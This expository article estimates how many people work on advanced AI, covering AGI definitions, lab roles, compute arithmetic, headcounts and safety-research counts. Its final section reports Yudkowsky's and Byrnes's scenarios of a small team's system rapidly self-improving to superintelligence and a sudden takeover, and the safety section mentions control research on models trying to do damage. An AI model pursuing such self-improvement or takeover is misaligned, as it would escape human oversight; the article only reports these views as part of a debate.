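# Individual contributions and collective effort in AGI research: how many people work on advanced AI, and how that scale matters

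## What counts as AGI research and what it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Several companies are trying to build one. They employ scientists, programmers, hardware specialists and salespeople, and they use enormous amounts of computing power. It is unclear how many people the work takes and how much any one of them changes the outcome. People who debate these questions often misunderstand each other because they mean different things by "AGI" or "research".

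According to Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper to describe systems that would rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed. Shane Legg, unaware of that paper, coined the term again in 2001 for the title of a book by Ben Goertzel.

Most current work towards AGI involves what the industry calls frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable at a given time. A frontier lab is an organisation that trains them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, puts the number of these labs at "a handful" on its data page *Leading AI companies*. Its estimate of how much computing power the largest developers use, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), covers OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence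 Labs and SpaceXAI. The list will change, since a lab that stops training models near the top of the field stops being a frontier lab.

### Whose work counts

OpenAI, in its Charter of 2018, defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Take that literally and a great many people are working on AGI. The researcher who trains a model counts, but so does the programmer who connects it to a company's accounts so that it can do the bookkeeping. Robot builders have a claim too, since plenty of valuable work is physical. (OpenAI has since shifted its emphasis. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes new company principles that dwell less on a future AGI and more on present concerns, though OpenAI still gives as its mission that AGI should benefit all of humanity.)

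*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a different test, which is whether a system can match "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides cognition into ten abilities, based on a theory that psychologists use to design intelligence tests, and gives each a tenth of the total score. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to go on learning and retaining new things. The definition concerns "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and it leaves out physical skills. It therefore excludes the work of the bookkeeping programmer and the robot builder, while a university researcher's work on how a network might form lasting memories is central to AGI research.

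François Chollet, an AI researcher, proposed a stricter definition in 2019. As the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) words it, an AGI can efficiently acquire new skills and solve novel problems that nobody designed or trained it for. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs contests on Chollet's puzzles, shortens this to a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. It rejects the economic definition, arguing that developers can "buy" skill with enough training data, which hides how well the system copes with anything unfamiliar. On this view, much of a frontier lab's daily work, such as gathering more examples of a task the model does badly, is not progress towards AGI, but a lone contestant's new learning method is. Consistent with this view, one aim of ARC Prize's 2026 contest is to increase the number of researchers exploring new ideas.

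The same system can count as AGI under one of these definitions and not under another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) uses several families of definition to test the claim that current systems are already AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Only the definitions based on task performance supported the claim. The psychometric and skill-learning definitions did not, and the economic ones were inconclusive without evidence that the systems were replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring himself, and his sources date from 2024 and 2025, so the results may not hold for newer models. The disagreement between the definitions is harder to dismiss, because they measure different things.

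What counts as AGI also depends on the performance threshold. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* framework, as summarized in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), calls a general system "Competent" when it performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, and "Expert" when it performs at the 90th. The everyday meaning of AGI is close to "Competent."

The definition of AGI research affects which projects get counted. For example, in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) tried to list every active AGI project in the world. They included projects that called themselves AGI projects or were building something others would call AGI, human-level intelligence or superintelligence. They counted computer simulations of the brain, but left out groups that did only deep learning,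 the training of large many-layered neural networks, unless those groups said explicitly that they were pursuing AGI. They listed projects that worked only on hardware or safety mechanisms in an appendix.

The rule was meant to keep deep learning, which had grown very fast, from swamping the survey. But under it, the four largest AGI efforts were DeepMind, OpenAI and two brain-research projects in Lausanne, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. Deep learning is the technique behind today's frontier models, so a survey with the same rule would now leave out much of the work that contributes to them. Relying on how projects describe themselves has the opposite problem of including too many. Fitzgerald and colleagues found many projects that claimed to focus on AGI but showed no other sign of working on it.

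### The jobs inside a lab

Counting the technical staff of frontier labs, regardless of what they think they are building, avoids some of this trouble but raises the problem of deciding who does research.

In principle, the work divides clearly by role. Research scientists come up with ideas for better models and design experiments to test them. Research engineers turn those ideas into code that can run on large computer systems. Infrastructure staff keep thousands of chips working together, and data staff collect, clean and produce the material a model learns from. Product staff build the applications customers use to access the finished model.

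In practice, only the product staff are easy to tell apart from the rest. Suppose somebody thinks that a modified Transformer (the network design behind most language models) would learn more from the same amount of computing power. To find out, the team has to program the old and new versions equally well, since otherwise the test may only show which code was worse. Both versions need the same data in the same form, and the machines must not fail halfway through. Because a trick that helps a small model may do nothing for a big one, the team also has to repeat the comparison at larger sizes, where all of this work gets harder. It is hard to say whether the person who keeps the larger run from crashing is doing research, because the result depends on that person as much as on whoever had the idea.

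Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Tokens* shows how far the two roles have merged. It puts both titles on a single post, and its sample projects cover research (comparing the efficiency of two Transformer variants), data (turning Wikipedia into a convenient dataset) and infrastructure (spreading a training job over thousands of processors). On its general careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, Anthropic tells applicants that "engineers here do lots of research, and researchers do lots of engineering", that all its papers have engineers among the authors, and that about half its technical staff had no earlier experience in machine learning. A 2025 version of the page, *Join the team*, also stated that research and engineering hires shared one title, "Member of Technical Staff", but the current page no longer has that line.

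This is recruitment material from one company, and a company short of engineers has a strong incentive to tell them they will shape the science. Other labs may separate the jobs more. But outsiders can check the shared authorship, and it means that counting only people with "scientist" in their title would miss people who write the papers.

Even product staff can't be cleanly separated from research staff. In another job advertisement, Anthropic asks for strong product instincts and a record of building applications that people use, and lists experience with research tools and experimentation platforms as an advantage. Someone in that job might work on both customer features and tools for the training team.

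Part-time contributions like these are the reason to count people in full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is one person's full working time. An employee who spends half the week on model research counts as half an FTE, although a staff list would show a whole person. Fitzgerald and colleagues measured project size by full-time personnel, but warned that it is a rough and possibly misleading proxy for the capacity to build AGI, which also depends on talent, funding, management and computing power.

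### What goes into a model

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a recipe for calculating with them. Training gradually adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs come closer to what its makers want. This requires data to learn from, such as text, images, computer code and material generated by other models. It also requires methods (the design of the network and the procedure for training it), people to improve the methods and choose the data, and computing power, usually called compute.

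These inputs can partly substitute for each other. The clearest case is algorithmic progress, where better methods let a lab reach the same result with less compute. How far this substitution can go is among the hardest questions in the subject, as is whether a lab with many people and few chips can keep up with one that has few people and many chips.

Compute is at least countable. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Chip makers quote speeds in FLOP per second, and the total for a training run is the number of chips, times their speed, times the fraction of that speed they really achieve, times the seconds they run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for the H800, an Nvidia chip with the same peak speed as the better-known H100. They assume that the main phase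 of training achieves between 15% and 35% of the peak. At 30%, a thousand such chips running for thirty days give

1,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.3 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP.

A single chip at the same rate would take about 82 years, which is the clearest reason a gifted person with one good computer cannot repeat what a lab does.

Labs use several makes of chip, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) bases the conversion on how many operations each chip can perform per second on 8-bit numbers, a fast, low-precision format. The H100 manages 1,979 trillion. Amazon's Trainium2 manages 1,299 trillion, or about 0.66 of an H100, and Nvidia's newer GB200 is equivalent to 2.53 H100s. A lab with a thousand Trainium2s and a thousand GB200s therefore has roughly 3,190 H100-equivalents.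 The conversion uses peak speed, which chips may not reach in practice. Denain and Wu note that the H800 matches the H100's peak speed but moves data more slowly, so they assume lower utilisation for it.

FLOP measure work done, and H100-equivalents measure the hardware available to do it. Neither shows what the hardware was used for, which matters here. When people talk about the compute behind a famous model, they often mean the final training run, which produced the public version. Developers first run experiments, including trials at various sizes, tests of data, and models that are never released. Epoch AI notes that runs done to prepare for the final one are commonly called "derisking runs". Inference, which means running the finished model to answer users, comes after training.

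The final training run is the smaller part of development. Denain and Wu estimated its share of research and development compute spending at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% for the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% for another Chinese company, MiniMax. These are rough estimates for only three companies, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12% if one family of models is excluded. The final run's share of the operations performed is probably higher than its share of spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do. Serving users also takes a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for inference and the other half for research and training.

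People in a lab are often limited by research compute, the part that goes to experiments, because they can't test a promising idea without chips. But if most of the expense lies in finding out what works, somebody who already knows can skip much of it. Denain and Wu suggest that followers might copy the frontier for a fraction of the original cost. Their data do not settle the question, since MiniMax's larger share for final runs fits the suggestion but Z.ai's share does not.

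### Ten people and a summer

The founders of the field expected to need far less. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and two colleagues, 1955) outlined a "2 month, 10 man study" at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. The group would try to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. The four researchers thought "a carefully selected group of scientists" could make a significant advance on one or more of these problems in one summer.

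"A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence" (1955) acknowledges that the computers of the day might be too slow and too small to imitate many higher functions of the brain. But it says "the major obstacle is not lack of machine capacity" but that nobody knew how to write programs that made full use of the machines. The four proposers included an experienced engineer, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM, who had helped design the company's 701 computer.

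A present-day frontier lab has the same goals but needs a permanent organisation, with people whose whole job is to keep the cluster running or prepare the data. Many of its experiments also need more chips than any university summer school could borrow. Anthropic says in the advertisement for its double-titled post that the most important AI research "will be big science". But the fact that labs are large does not prove that they have to be. It is still unclear how much of the progress came from the organisation, how much from the machines, and how much from a few good ideas that a group of ten, like the one proposed for Dartmouth, might have had.

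People who ask the same thing today tend towards one of three answers:

- One person or a small team can still make the decisive advance, because the right idea can be worth more than any amount of routine effort.
- Progress is the sum of many people's work, most of it small improvements and engineering that no individual could supply alone.
- Computing power decides, and researchers matter mainly through how much of it they have and how well they use it.

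Few people hold any of these views in a pure form, and which one they favor depends partly on how they define AGI. Somebody who thinks the missing piece is efficient learning can easily imagine a small group discovering it. If AGI means a system that does most paid work, there is a long list of jobs to work through. OpenAI, for example, defined AGI in economic terms in its Charter and expected to need "substantial resources".

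The disagreement depends on several questions that evidence can at least narrow. If a lab doubles its researchers, does it get twice the progress, or do they duplicate each other's work and wait for the same chips? Can AI systems take over enough of the research to make the number of humans unimportant? Do ordinary staff or outsiders have any say in what the labs build if others control the chips and the payroll? How large is an exceptional person's counterfactual contribution, meaning the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them? A researcher who made a famous discovery may have a small counterfactual contribution if a rival was a month away from the same result.

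## How many people work on advanced AI

Between a few thousand and a few million people work on advanced AI, depending on who is included. The largest group is everyone whose job involves building or applying AI. It includes researchers who publish at the main machine-learning conferences, technical staff at the leading AI companies, and the much smaller number of people who train frontier models. These smaller groups overlap only partly, because an engineer at a lab may never publish anything. AI safety researchers, who try to stop AI systems from causing serious harm, overlap with all of these groups. Some work at labs, some at universities, and some at charities that don't train models.

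### Practitioners

In 2017 the Chinese internet company Tencent estimated that there were about 300,000 AI researchers and practitioners worldwide. The field has grown a great deal in the nine years since. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) cites a finding by Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff, that research and engineering hiring across the sector had risen by 23% a year since 2022. If the whole field had grown at that rate since 2017, it would now have about 1.9 million people. This estimate is little better than a guess, because the rate describes hiring at some of the world's most sought-after employers and doesn't cover the years before 2022.

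A bigger problem is how to define "practitioner". Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026), in *How much technical talent is there?*, looked for machine-learning researchers at IT consultancies, which build and run software for other companies. They found 403 consultancies that offered machine-learning services, with about 3.27 million employees in total. Counting everyone who works at a company that sells AI services would therefore give a total in the millions from consultancies alone. But only about 1,121 of those employees, or roughly one in 2,900, met the study's definition of technical research talent (80% confidence interval 252 to 3,165). The study found nobody who qualified at 126 of the firms.

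The interval is wide because it is hard to recognise a researcher from a résumé. Two people read 585 LinkedIn profiles and marked each one as a researcher or not. The team then looked for keyword filters and language-model prompts that reproduced those judgements. The final method accepted 79% of the researchers and rejected 92.6% of everyone else. Wrongly accepting the remaining 7.4% in a group of 3.27 million people, almost none of them researchers, would produce about 240,000 false positives, more than 200 times the study's final estimate. Schons and colleagues therefore had to make assumptions about how rare researchers are at consultancies, and the result depends heavily on them.

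Schons and colleagues also tested the method on companies where they knew roughly what to expect. For Anthropic, which then had about 2,000 employees, it estimated nine machine-learning researchers, with a range from one to 26. They call this implausibly low and blame assumptions that suited consultancies but not a frontier lab, as well as their reliance for Anthropic on keyword searches alone, without a language model to read individual résumés. Any count of AI researchers based on job profiles faces the same difficulty, though usually less obviously.

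Some of the consultancies have real ability. Eight organisations, not all of them from the list of 403, attempted a three-day research programming task, and five did well enough for at least a conditional recommendation. Still, the number of people who work with AI is a very poor guide to how many could improve a frontier model.

### Conference authors

A stricter count includes only people who have published. The three main machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, accepted 2,701 papers in 2019 and 12,249 in 2025, an increase of about 29% a year. In 2026, ICLR and ICML alone accepted 11,979, before NeurIPS had taken place.

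Turning papers into people requires two more numbers, the authors on an average paper and the papers an average author has in a year. Suppose these are 5 and 1.5. Then the 2025 conferences had

12,249 × 5 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 41,000 different authors.

Both of those inputs are assumptions. The total falls to about 24,000 with four authors per paper and two papers per author, and rises to about 57,000 with six authors per paper and 1.3 papers per author.

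This group includes students who will publish once and then leave research for banking, as well as specialists whose work has little to do with general-purpose AI. It excludes people whose papers were rejected by the conferences, which turn down 70% to 80% of submissions. It also excludes lab employees who do important work but can't publish it. According to Nolan, the Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. If labs become more secretive, authorship will become a worse measure of who is doing the research that matters to them.

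### Technical staff at the leading companies

Zeki avoids the publication problem by counting jobs. In August 2026 it used public information to identify 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles at ten companies. The count included research scientists, research engineers, applied scientists, machine-learning and deep-learning engineers, and members of technical staff. It excluded managers, executives, interns, customer-facing staff and anyone in a non-technical role.

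Nolan notes that the count may be too low because some people keep no public profile. It also excludes managers, including those who direct research and perhaps still do some of it. But "member of technical staff" can cover very different work, so a count that relies on that title is probably inflated by some engineers who maintain ordinary software. Nolan's article doesn't list the ten companies, so it is unclear how much of the Chinese industry the total includes.

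If a quarter of the eligible staff were missing from public sources, the true number at these companies would be about 28,000. If instead the count were complete but a quarter of the people in it did ordinary software work, the number would be about 16,000. A range of 15,000 to 30,000 therefore seems reasonable, although labs outside the ten companies would add to it.

Zeki found that research and engineering staff had grown by about 27% a year at Google DeepMind, 97% at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic started from a much smaller base than DeepMind, and a company of a hundred can double far more easily than one of several thousand. Some of the growth also comes from people moving between labs, which doesn't increase the number of people in the field.

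### Why total staff is a poor guide

The newest and firmest total is Anthropic's. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, the company's October 2026 stock-market filing gives about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, which covers the same filing, reports revenue of $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and $6.6 million per employee over the last twelve. Dividing total revenue by revenue per employee gives 5,000 people even before adding the revenue from late 2025, so the two reports are consistent. They don't confirm each other independently, since both rely on what Anthropic told investors.

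OpenAI's total is less certain. The organisation chart *OpenAI* (Palazzolo and Muppidi, 2026) gave roughly 4,000 employees in January. *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says* (Tetley, 2026) reported in March that the company wanted to grow much faster. Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors* gives the planned increase as roughly 4,500 to 8,000 employees by the end of 2026, or about twelve new people a day.

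When Palazzolo updated *OpenAI* (2026) in July, the chart again showed roughly 4,500 employees. Either the company had barely grown in four months or, more likely, the figure was out of date. Epoch AI warns that a staff count may already be months old when it is published. If OpenAI kept to its plan, it had a little under 7,000 employees by the end of September. That plan is only a target, so OpenAI probably has between 4,500 and 7,000 employees.

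OpenAI and Anthropic employ their own lawyers, recruiters and salespeople, while Google DeepMind can rely on the rest of Google for much of that work, so their staff totals don't measure the same thing. Epoch AI counts the main AI division of companies like Google, but cautions that the comparison isn't like-for-like and that people outside the division may also work on AI. Its counts aim to cover full-time permanent staff, so they leave out the part-time contractors who produce and label training data.

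Even an accurate total of lab employees would overstate the number of researchers. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) sorted the jobs that the leading labs were advertising in early March 2026. Research made up 12% of the openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Sales and related work was the largest category at both companies, and its share had risen in a year from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI.

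Many of these sales-related jobs have technical titles. A "Forward Deployed Engineer" or "Solutions Architect" helps customers fit AI into their business, and such roles alone made up 11% of Anthropic's openings and 17% of OpenAI's. Counting everyone on a staff list with "engineer" in their title would therefore include many people whose job is to help customers use the product.

Applying the advertised shares directly to the staff gives about 640 researchers at Anthropic and 315 at OpenAI, which is almost certainly too few. Companies advertise the jobs they want to fill next, while many current employees joined when the labs did little besides research. One advertisement may also lead to ten hires or to none. Denain and Hutcheson found 21 openings for OpenAI's chip project, which they put at 3% of the company's openings, so the 7% for research corresponds to only about 50 advertisements.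 Much of the work they class as engineering is also part of the research, as the mixed jobs at Anthropic show.

Like the advertisements, the two companies' past growth suggests that they add non-technical employees faster than technical ones. The Information reported in 2023 that Anthropic had grown from 85 employees at the start of the year to 300, and OpenAI from 375 in February to 770. Anthropic's total staff roughly tripled every year between the start of 2023 and September 2026, while its technical staff grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, according to Zeki. OpenAI's total staff grew by a factor of about 2.2 a year up to March 2026, and its technical staff by just under two. The periods don't match exactly, so these comparisons are approximate.

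### The people who train frontier models

The narrowest category is the people who design, run and improve the training of frontier models. Nolan describes those with the necessary experience as "a relatively small group". None of the counts above covers only these people, so any estimate of their number has to combine the other figures.

For a low estimate, we can take the advertised research shares at face value, which gives about 950 people at OpenAI and Anthropic together. If the other three of the five largest developers that Epoch AI tracks (Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI) average the same number per company, the five have about 2,400. This leaves out most of the engineers who keep training runs going. For a high estimate, we can assume that half of Zeki's 20,900 people work on frontier models, which gives a little over 10,000. That figure probably includes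 many people who adapt finished models for products.

Chinese labs would add to both. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* found that start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot mostly advertise for work on language models or products built on them, while larger companies spread their research more widely. Such a start-up may have a larger share of its staff on training than OpenAI does, but the postings don't show how many people it employs.

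The number of people working on advanced AI is probably between 2,000 and 10,000, and more likely near the middle of that range than at either end. This estimate counts jobs rather than full-time equivalents, and it excludes AI agents, which now do part of the labs' programming and research.

### Counting projects instead of people

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, counted projects instead. Its first survey found 45 active AGI projects in 30 countries in 2017. The second, by Fitzgerald and colleagues, found 72 in 37 countries in 2020.

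Most of this apparent 60% growth in three years came from better searching. For the second survey, the team also searched a company database and a code-sharing site, and followed up suggestions from readers. They found many projects that had existed in 2017 but that the institute had missed, which brings the 2017 total to 70. By 2020, 13 of those had become inactive and 15 new ones had appeared, so the real increase was from 70 to 72.

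The number of AGI projects can stay flat while the number of people working on them changes. In 2020 the largest projects already had over 100 times as many full-time staff as the smallest, yet each counted once. The count stays the same if a lab grows from 300 people to 4,000, but rises by two if two hobbyists each start an AGI project at home. The survey's total of 72 projects in 37 countries also makes AGI research seem more scattered than it was, because most of the projects were small or medium-sized and the work that needs thousands of chips was in very few places.

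The surveys are still useful because they include small projects that a count weighted by staff would hardly register. If AGI depends on an idea that the large labs aren't pursuing, one of these projects might have it. Fitzgerald and colleagues treat their count of 72 projects as a lower bound, because they relied on public information and searched mainly in English.

### AI safety researchers

According to a September 2025 count, about 1,100 full-time equivalents worked on AI safety. Around 600 did technical work, such as studying what happens inside a model or testing it for dangerous abilities. The other 500 or so did non-technical work, such as policy and advocacy. An earlier count by the same person, for 2022, found 300 technical and 100 non-technical workers.

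The compiler used web searches and an AI research tool to find organisations that work on safety, then checked their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications to make what he called an intuitive guess at the number of full-time staff. For large labs, he tried to count only the safety teams, and estimated 40 technical FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. The largest technical entry was the UK government's AI Security Institute, with 50.

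Readers found both undercounts and overcounts in the list. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, at Berkeley, said it had about 18 technical FTEs, not the 10 listed. Another reader put DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, and others noted that Chinese research groups were missing. Somebody at a Cambridge institute listed at 25 thought only about a quarter of its work was relevant, and one organisation appeared twice. Mistakes like these are easy to correct and may partly cancel out.

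The same Berkeley researcher's more serious objection was that the list counts people at safety organisations rather than people who work on safety. It leaves out a university professor who spends most of her time making models harder to manipulate but calls herself a machine-learning researcher, and a lab employee who does safety work two days a week. The compiler largely accepted this.

His growth rate is also doubtful. He fitted a curve to the number of technical FTEs from 2010 to 2025 and got 21% a year. But he gave every organisation its 2025 staff for each year since its founding, so DeepMind is counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. This inflates the early years and makes growth look slower than it was. Comparing the totals he published for 2022 and 2025 gives 40% a year, but this is probably too high because the later search was more thorough. One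 reader noticed that he kept revising the numbers for past years upwards as he discovered groups that already existed. The reader reckoned that if the same happens to the 2025 figure, it is 50% to 100% too low.

Conference papers suggest that the list misses many people. A 2026 analysis used a language model to identify AI safety papers from the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had accepted since 2019. It found nine in 2019 (0.3% of that year's papers), 744 in 2025 (6.1%) and 999 in 2026 (8.3%), even without NeurIPS.

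Most of the safety papers had no apparent link to a known safety organisation, programme or funder. Authors' employers and acknowledgements showed such links for five of the nine papers in 2019, but for only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text was available. This check probably missed around a tenth of the links, which is far too few to change the conclusion. If each paper had five authors and each author wrote 1.5 papers, as assumed earlier, about 2,500 people wrote the 744 papers of 2025. Many of them will have spent only part of the year on safety.

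The definition of a safety paper is debatable. The largest category across all years was interpretability, the study of how models work internally, with 657 papers. Nearly 600 more dealt with adversarial robustness or red-teaming, meaning attempts to make models fail and defences against them. Some of this work is useful to any company that wants a reliable product, whether or not it worries about catastrophe. Only nine papers were about control, which in this field means keeping a model from doing damage even if it is trying to. But a count of main-conference papers misses a lot of safety research that appears only in blog posts, reports and workshop papers.

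The 600 technical FTEs are equal to about 3% of Zeki's 20,900, but many of the 600 work at universities or charities, while Zeki counted only companies. The 8.3% of papers covers only published work, and the labs keep secret much of what they do to make models more capable. Neither figure is a good estimate of the share of frontier work that goes into safety, but both are under a tenth.

A year of growth at 21% to 40% would bring the 1,100 FTEs to between 1,300 and 1,500 by late 2026. If the list left out enough people that the true total is 50% to 100% higher, as the reader suggested, the range is 2,000 to 3,100.

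### Ranges for each group

The ranges below are judgements based on these figures, not statistical intervals. The practitioner range is the weakest. It starts a little above Tencent's old number and ends above the extrapolated 1.9 million, because a broad enough definition could include much of the software industry.

| Group | Latest figure | Who counts | Likely error | Range, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
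| AI practitioners | 300,000 (Tencent, 2017) | Researchers and people who apply AI at work | Old, and very sensitive to the definition | 500,000 to 3 million people |
| Conference authors | 12,249 papers (2025) | Authors accepted at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR in a year | Misses secret work, includes many unrelated topics | 25,000 to 60,000 people |
| Technical staff at leading companies | 20,900 (Zeki, August 2026, in Nolan) | Research and advanced-engineering roles at ten companies | Misses people with no public profile, includes some ordinary engineers | 15,000 to 30,000 people |
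| All staff of OpenAI and Anthropic | About 4,500 (July 2026) and 5,300 (September 2026) | Every employee, including sales and administration | OpenAI's figure is probably out of date | 10,000 to 12,000 people |
| People who train frontier models | No direct count | Staff who design, run or improve the training | Depends on how much engineering counts as training | 2,000 to 10,000 people |
| AI safety | About 1,100 FTEs (September 2025) | Staff of known safety organisations and teams | Misses people elsewhere who work on safety | 1,300 to 3,000 FTEs |

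## The view that one person or a small team can make the decisive advance

Some people believe that one person outside the frontier labs who has the right idea could matter more than the few thousand people who train frontier models. They usually accept that the labs' models are impressive, but they think the models lack something important and that finding it will depend more on insight than on the number of researchers.

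### Carmack's bet on short code

John Carmack, the lead programmer of the video games Doom and Quake, explained why he chose to work on AGI in *John Carmack* (Lex Fridman Podcast, 2022). After years of work on virtual reality, he was choosing between cheap nuclear fission and AGI. Fission would need politics and "decent sized teams", neither of which he enjoyed. He thought AGI offered a single individual more leverage than at perhaps any other time in history.

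He thought the program for an AGI would probably be tens of thousands of lines long, not millions, making it "code that conceivably one individual could write", unlike a web browser or an operating system. He guessed that fewer than six key insights were missing, each short enough to fit on the back of an envelope. He also expected to find early versions of them in old papers, including work that people had abandoned because their computers could only handle tiny networks. The big labs seemed unlikely to look there because, in his account, their researchers all talk to each other, chase the same ideas, and can copy a rival's result within a month or two.

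Later in the interview, Carmack described a smaller role for the individual, who might make the discovery but would need many others to finish the work. He said the insights would only work with plenty of data and "GPUs at scale" (graphics processors, the type of chip most AI runs on). He guessed that a human-level AGI would need thousands of GPUs just to run, and might cost $1,000 an hour at first. The breakthrough he had in mind was a system that learns roughly like a toddler with a learning disability, and he gave it a 55% to 60% chance of appearing somewhere by about 2030. After that, he said, you could "deploy an army of engineers", along with cognitive scientists and education specialists, to develop it.

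Carmack founded Keen Technologies in 2022 to pursue this, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, joined a year later. In a 2025 talk, Carmack showed a system that learned old Atari games in real time by watching a screen through a camera and moving a real joystick, although he had earlier called working with physical objects "an enormous handicap". The system addresses a real weakness of most game-playing programs, which learn in simulators that wait for them to decide. But it is still far from the toddler, and Keen had not by then shown outsiders any of the handful of insights Carmack was looking for.

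### Yudkowsky's small group and Byrnes's brain-like algorithm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, believed that "real AI would likely emerge from a small group rather than a large industry", according to Paul Christiano, a safety researcher and long-time critic of his. Christiano's description is quoted under *Foom and Doom 1*.

Yudkowsky popularized a scenario in which a small team has a key insight and builds a system that uses very little compute. By improving its own design, the system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent, meaning far better than humans at almost everything, within months or even days. Because he thought human brains were badly inefficient and human institutions worse, he expected that an AI capable of AI research would soon outdo both. Christiano and the economist Robin Hanson replied that technologies tend to improve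 through many smaller steps.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on self-improvement. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that large language models are the wrong kind of algorithm. They get most of their ability by imitating human text, and in his view developers use enormous amounts of compute and engineering to work around what is missing. He thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found yet.

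Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It has about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of cells, and he thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm. The design has to fit in the genome, and evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people used the same brain that evolved on the savannah to invent farming, science and rockets. Byrnes takes this as proof that a general learning algorithm exists and that people could discover it.

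He expects such an algorithm to need only about one gaming GPU, for training as well as for running. He puts the training compute at a thousandth of what developers used for language models in 2022. For GPT-4 he uses a figure of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so his estimate comes to about 2 × 10²² FLOP. If an H100 achieves 30% of its peak speed, as in the earlier example, ten of them would take

2 × 10²² ÷ (10 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3) ≈ 6.7 million seconds,

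or 78 days. Byrnes expects people to use ten H100s or so and to finish in a couple of weeks, so he must be assuming better use of the chips or even fewer operations. Still, either version is affordable. A reader of *Foom and Doom 1* estimated in 2025 that 3 × 10²³ FLOP, perhaps as much as a human brain performs in a lifetime, cost about $200,000. At that price, 2 × 10²² FLOP would cost around $13,000.

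Byrnes also thinks that once the new approach does anything that looks like a step towards AGI, another 0 to 30 person-years of research would take it to superintelligence. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a forecast scenario in which he says the same progress takes millions of person-years. He expects progress to resemble AlphaZero's, a program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. Getting it to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that took little more.

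The 30 person-years cover only the final stage of the work. Byrnes says most of the work comes earlier, while the approach still looks irrelevant. He also expects the final team to draw on some 100,000 neuroscience papers for any details it needs. Even if he is right about the final stage, thousands of people would have contributed to it, most of them without thinking about AGI.

Carmack rejects the prospect of the sudden takeover that Yudkowsky and Byrnes fear, but their cases for a small team rest on the same three premises. The missing piece must be an idea, not simply more chips, data or engineering. It must be compact enough for a few people to work out and write down. They must also be able to find and test it with modest resources. A theory of intelligence might fit on one page and still need a data centre to test, so an idea that meets the second condition may not meet the third.

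### What small groups have done

The best-known precedent is AlexNet, a neural network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered in a 2012 contest to name the objects in photographs. Its top five guesses missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The three researchers had trained it on two cheap gaming graphics cards in less than a week. The result led much of the field to switch to deep learning.

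AlexNet is weaker evidence that the field was missing an idea. Networks with many layers, and the basic method for training them, were decades old. The AlexNet team had fast graphics chips and 1.2 million labelled photographs, which earlier researchers lacked and other people had supplied. The team also had to write very good code for the chips.

The Transformer fits Carmack's picture better. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, published it in 2017 and trained the larger version on eight GPUs in three and a half days. The design can be explained in a few pages, and a university could have afforded the experiment that showed its value. Byrnes points out that Transformers and older networks called LSTMs improve along different curves as compute grows, so he thinks today's curves are a poor guide to how much compute a new algorithm would need.

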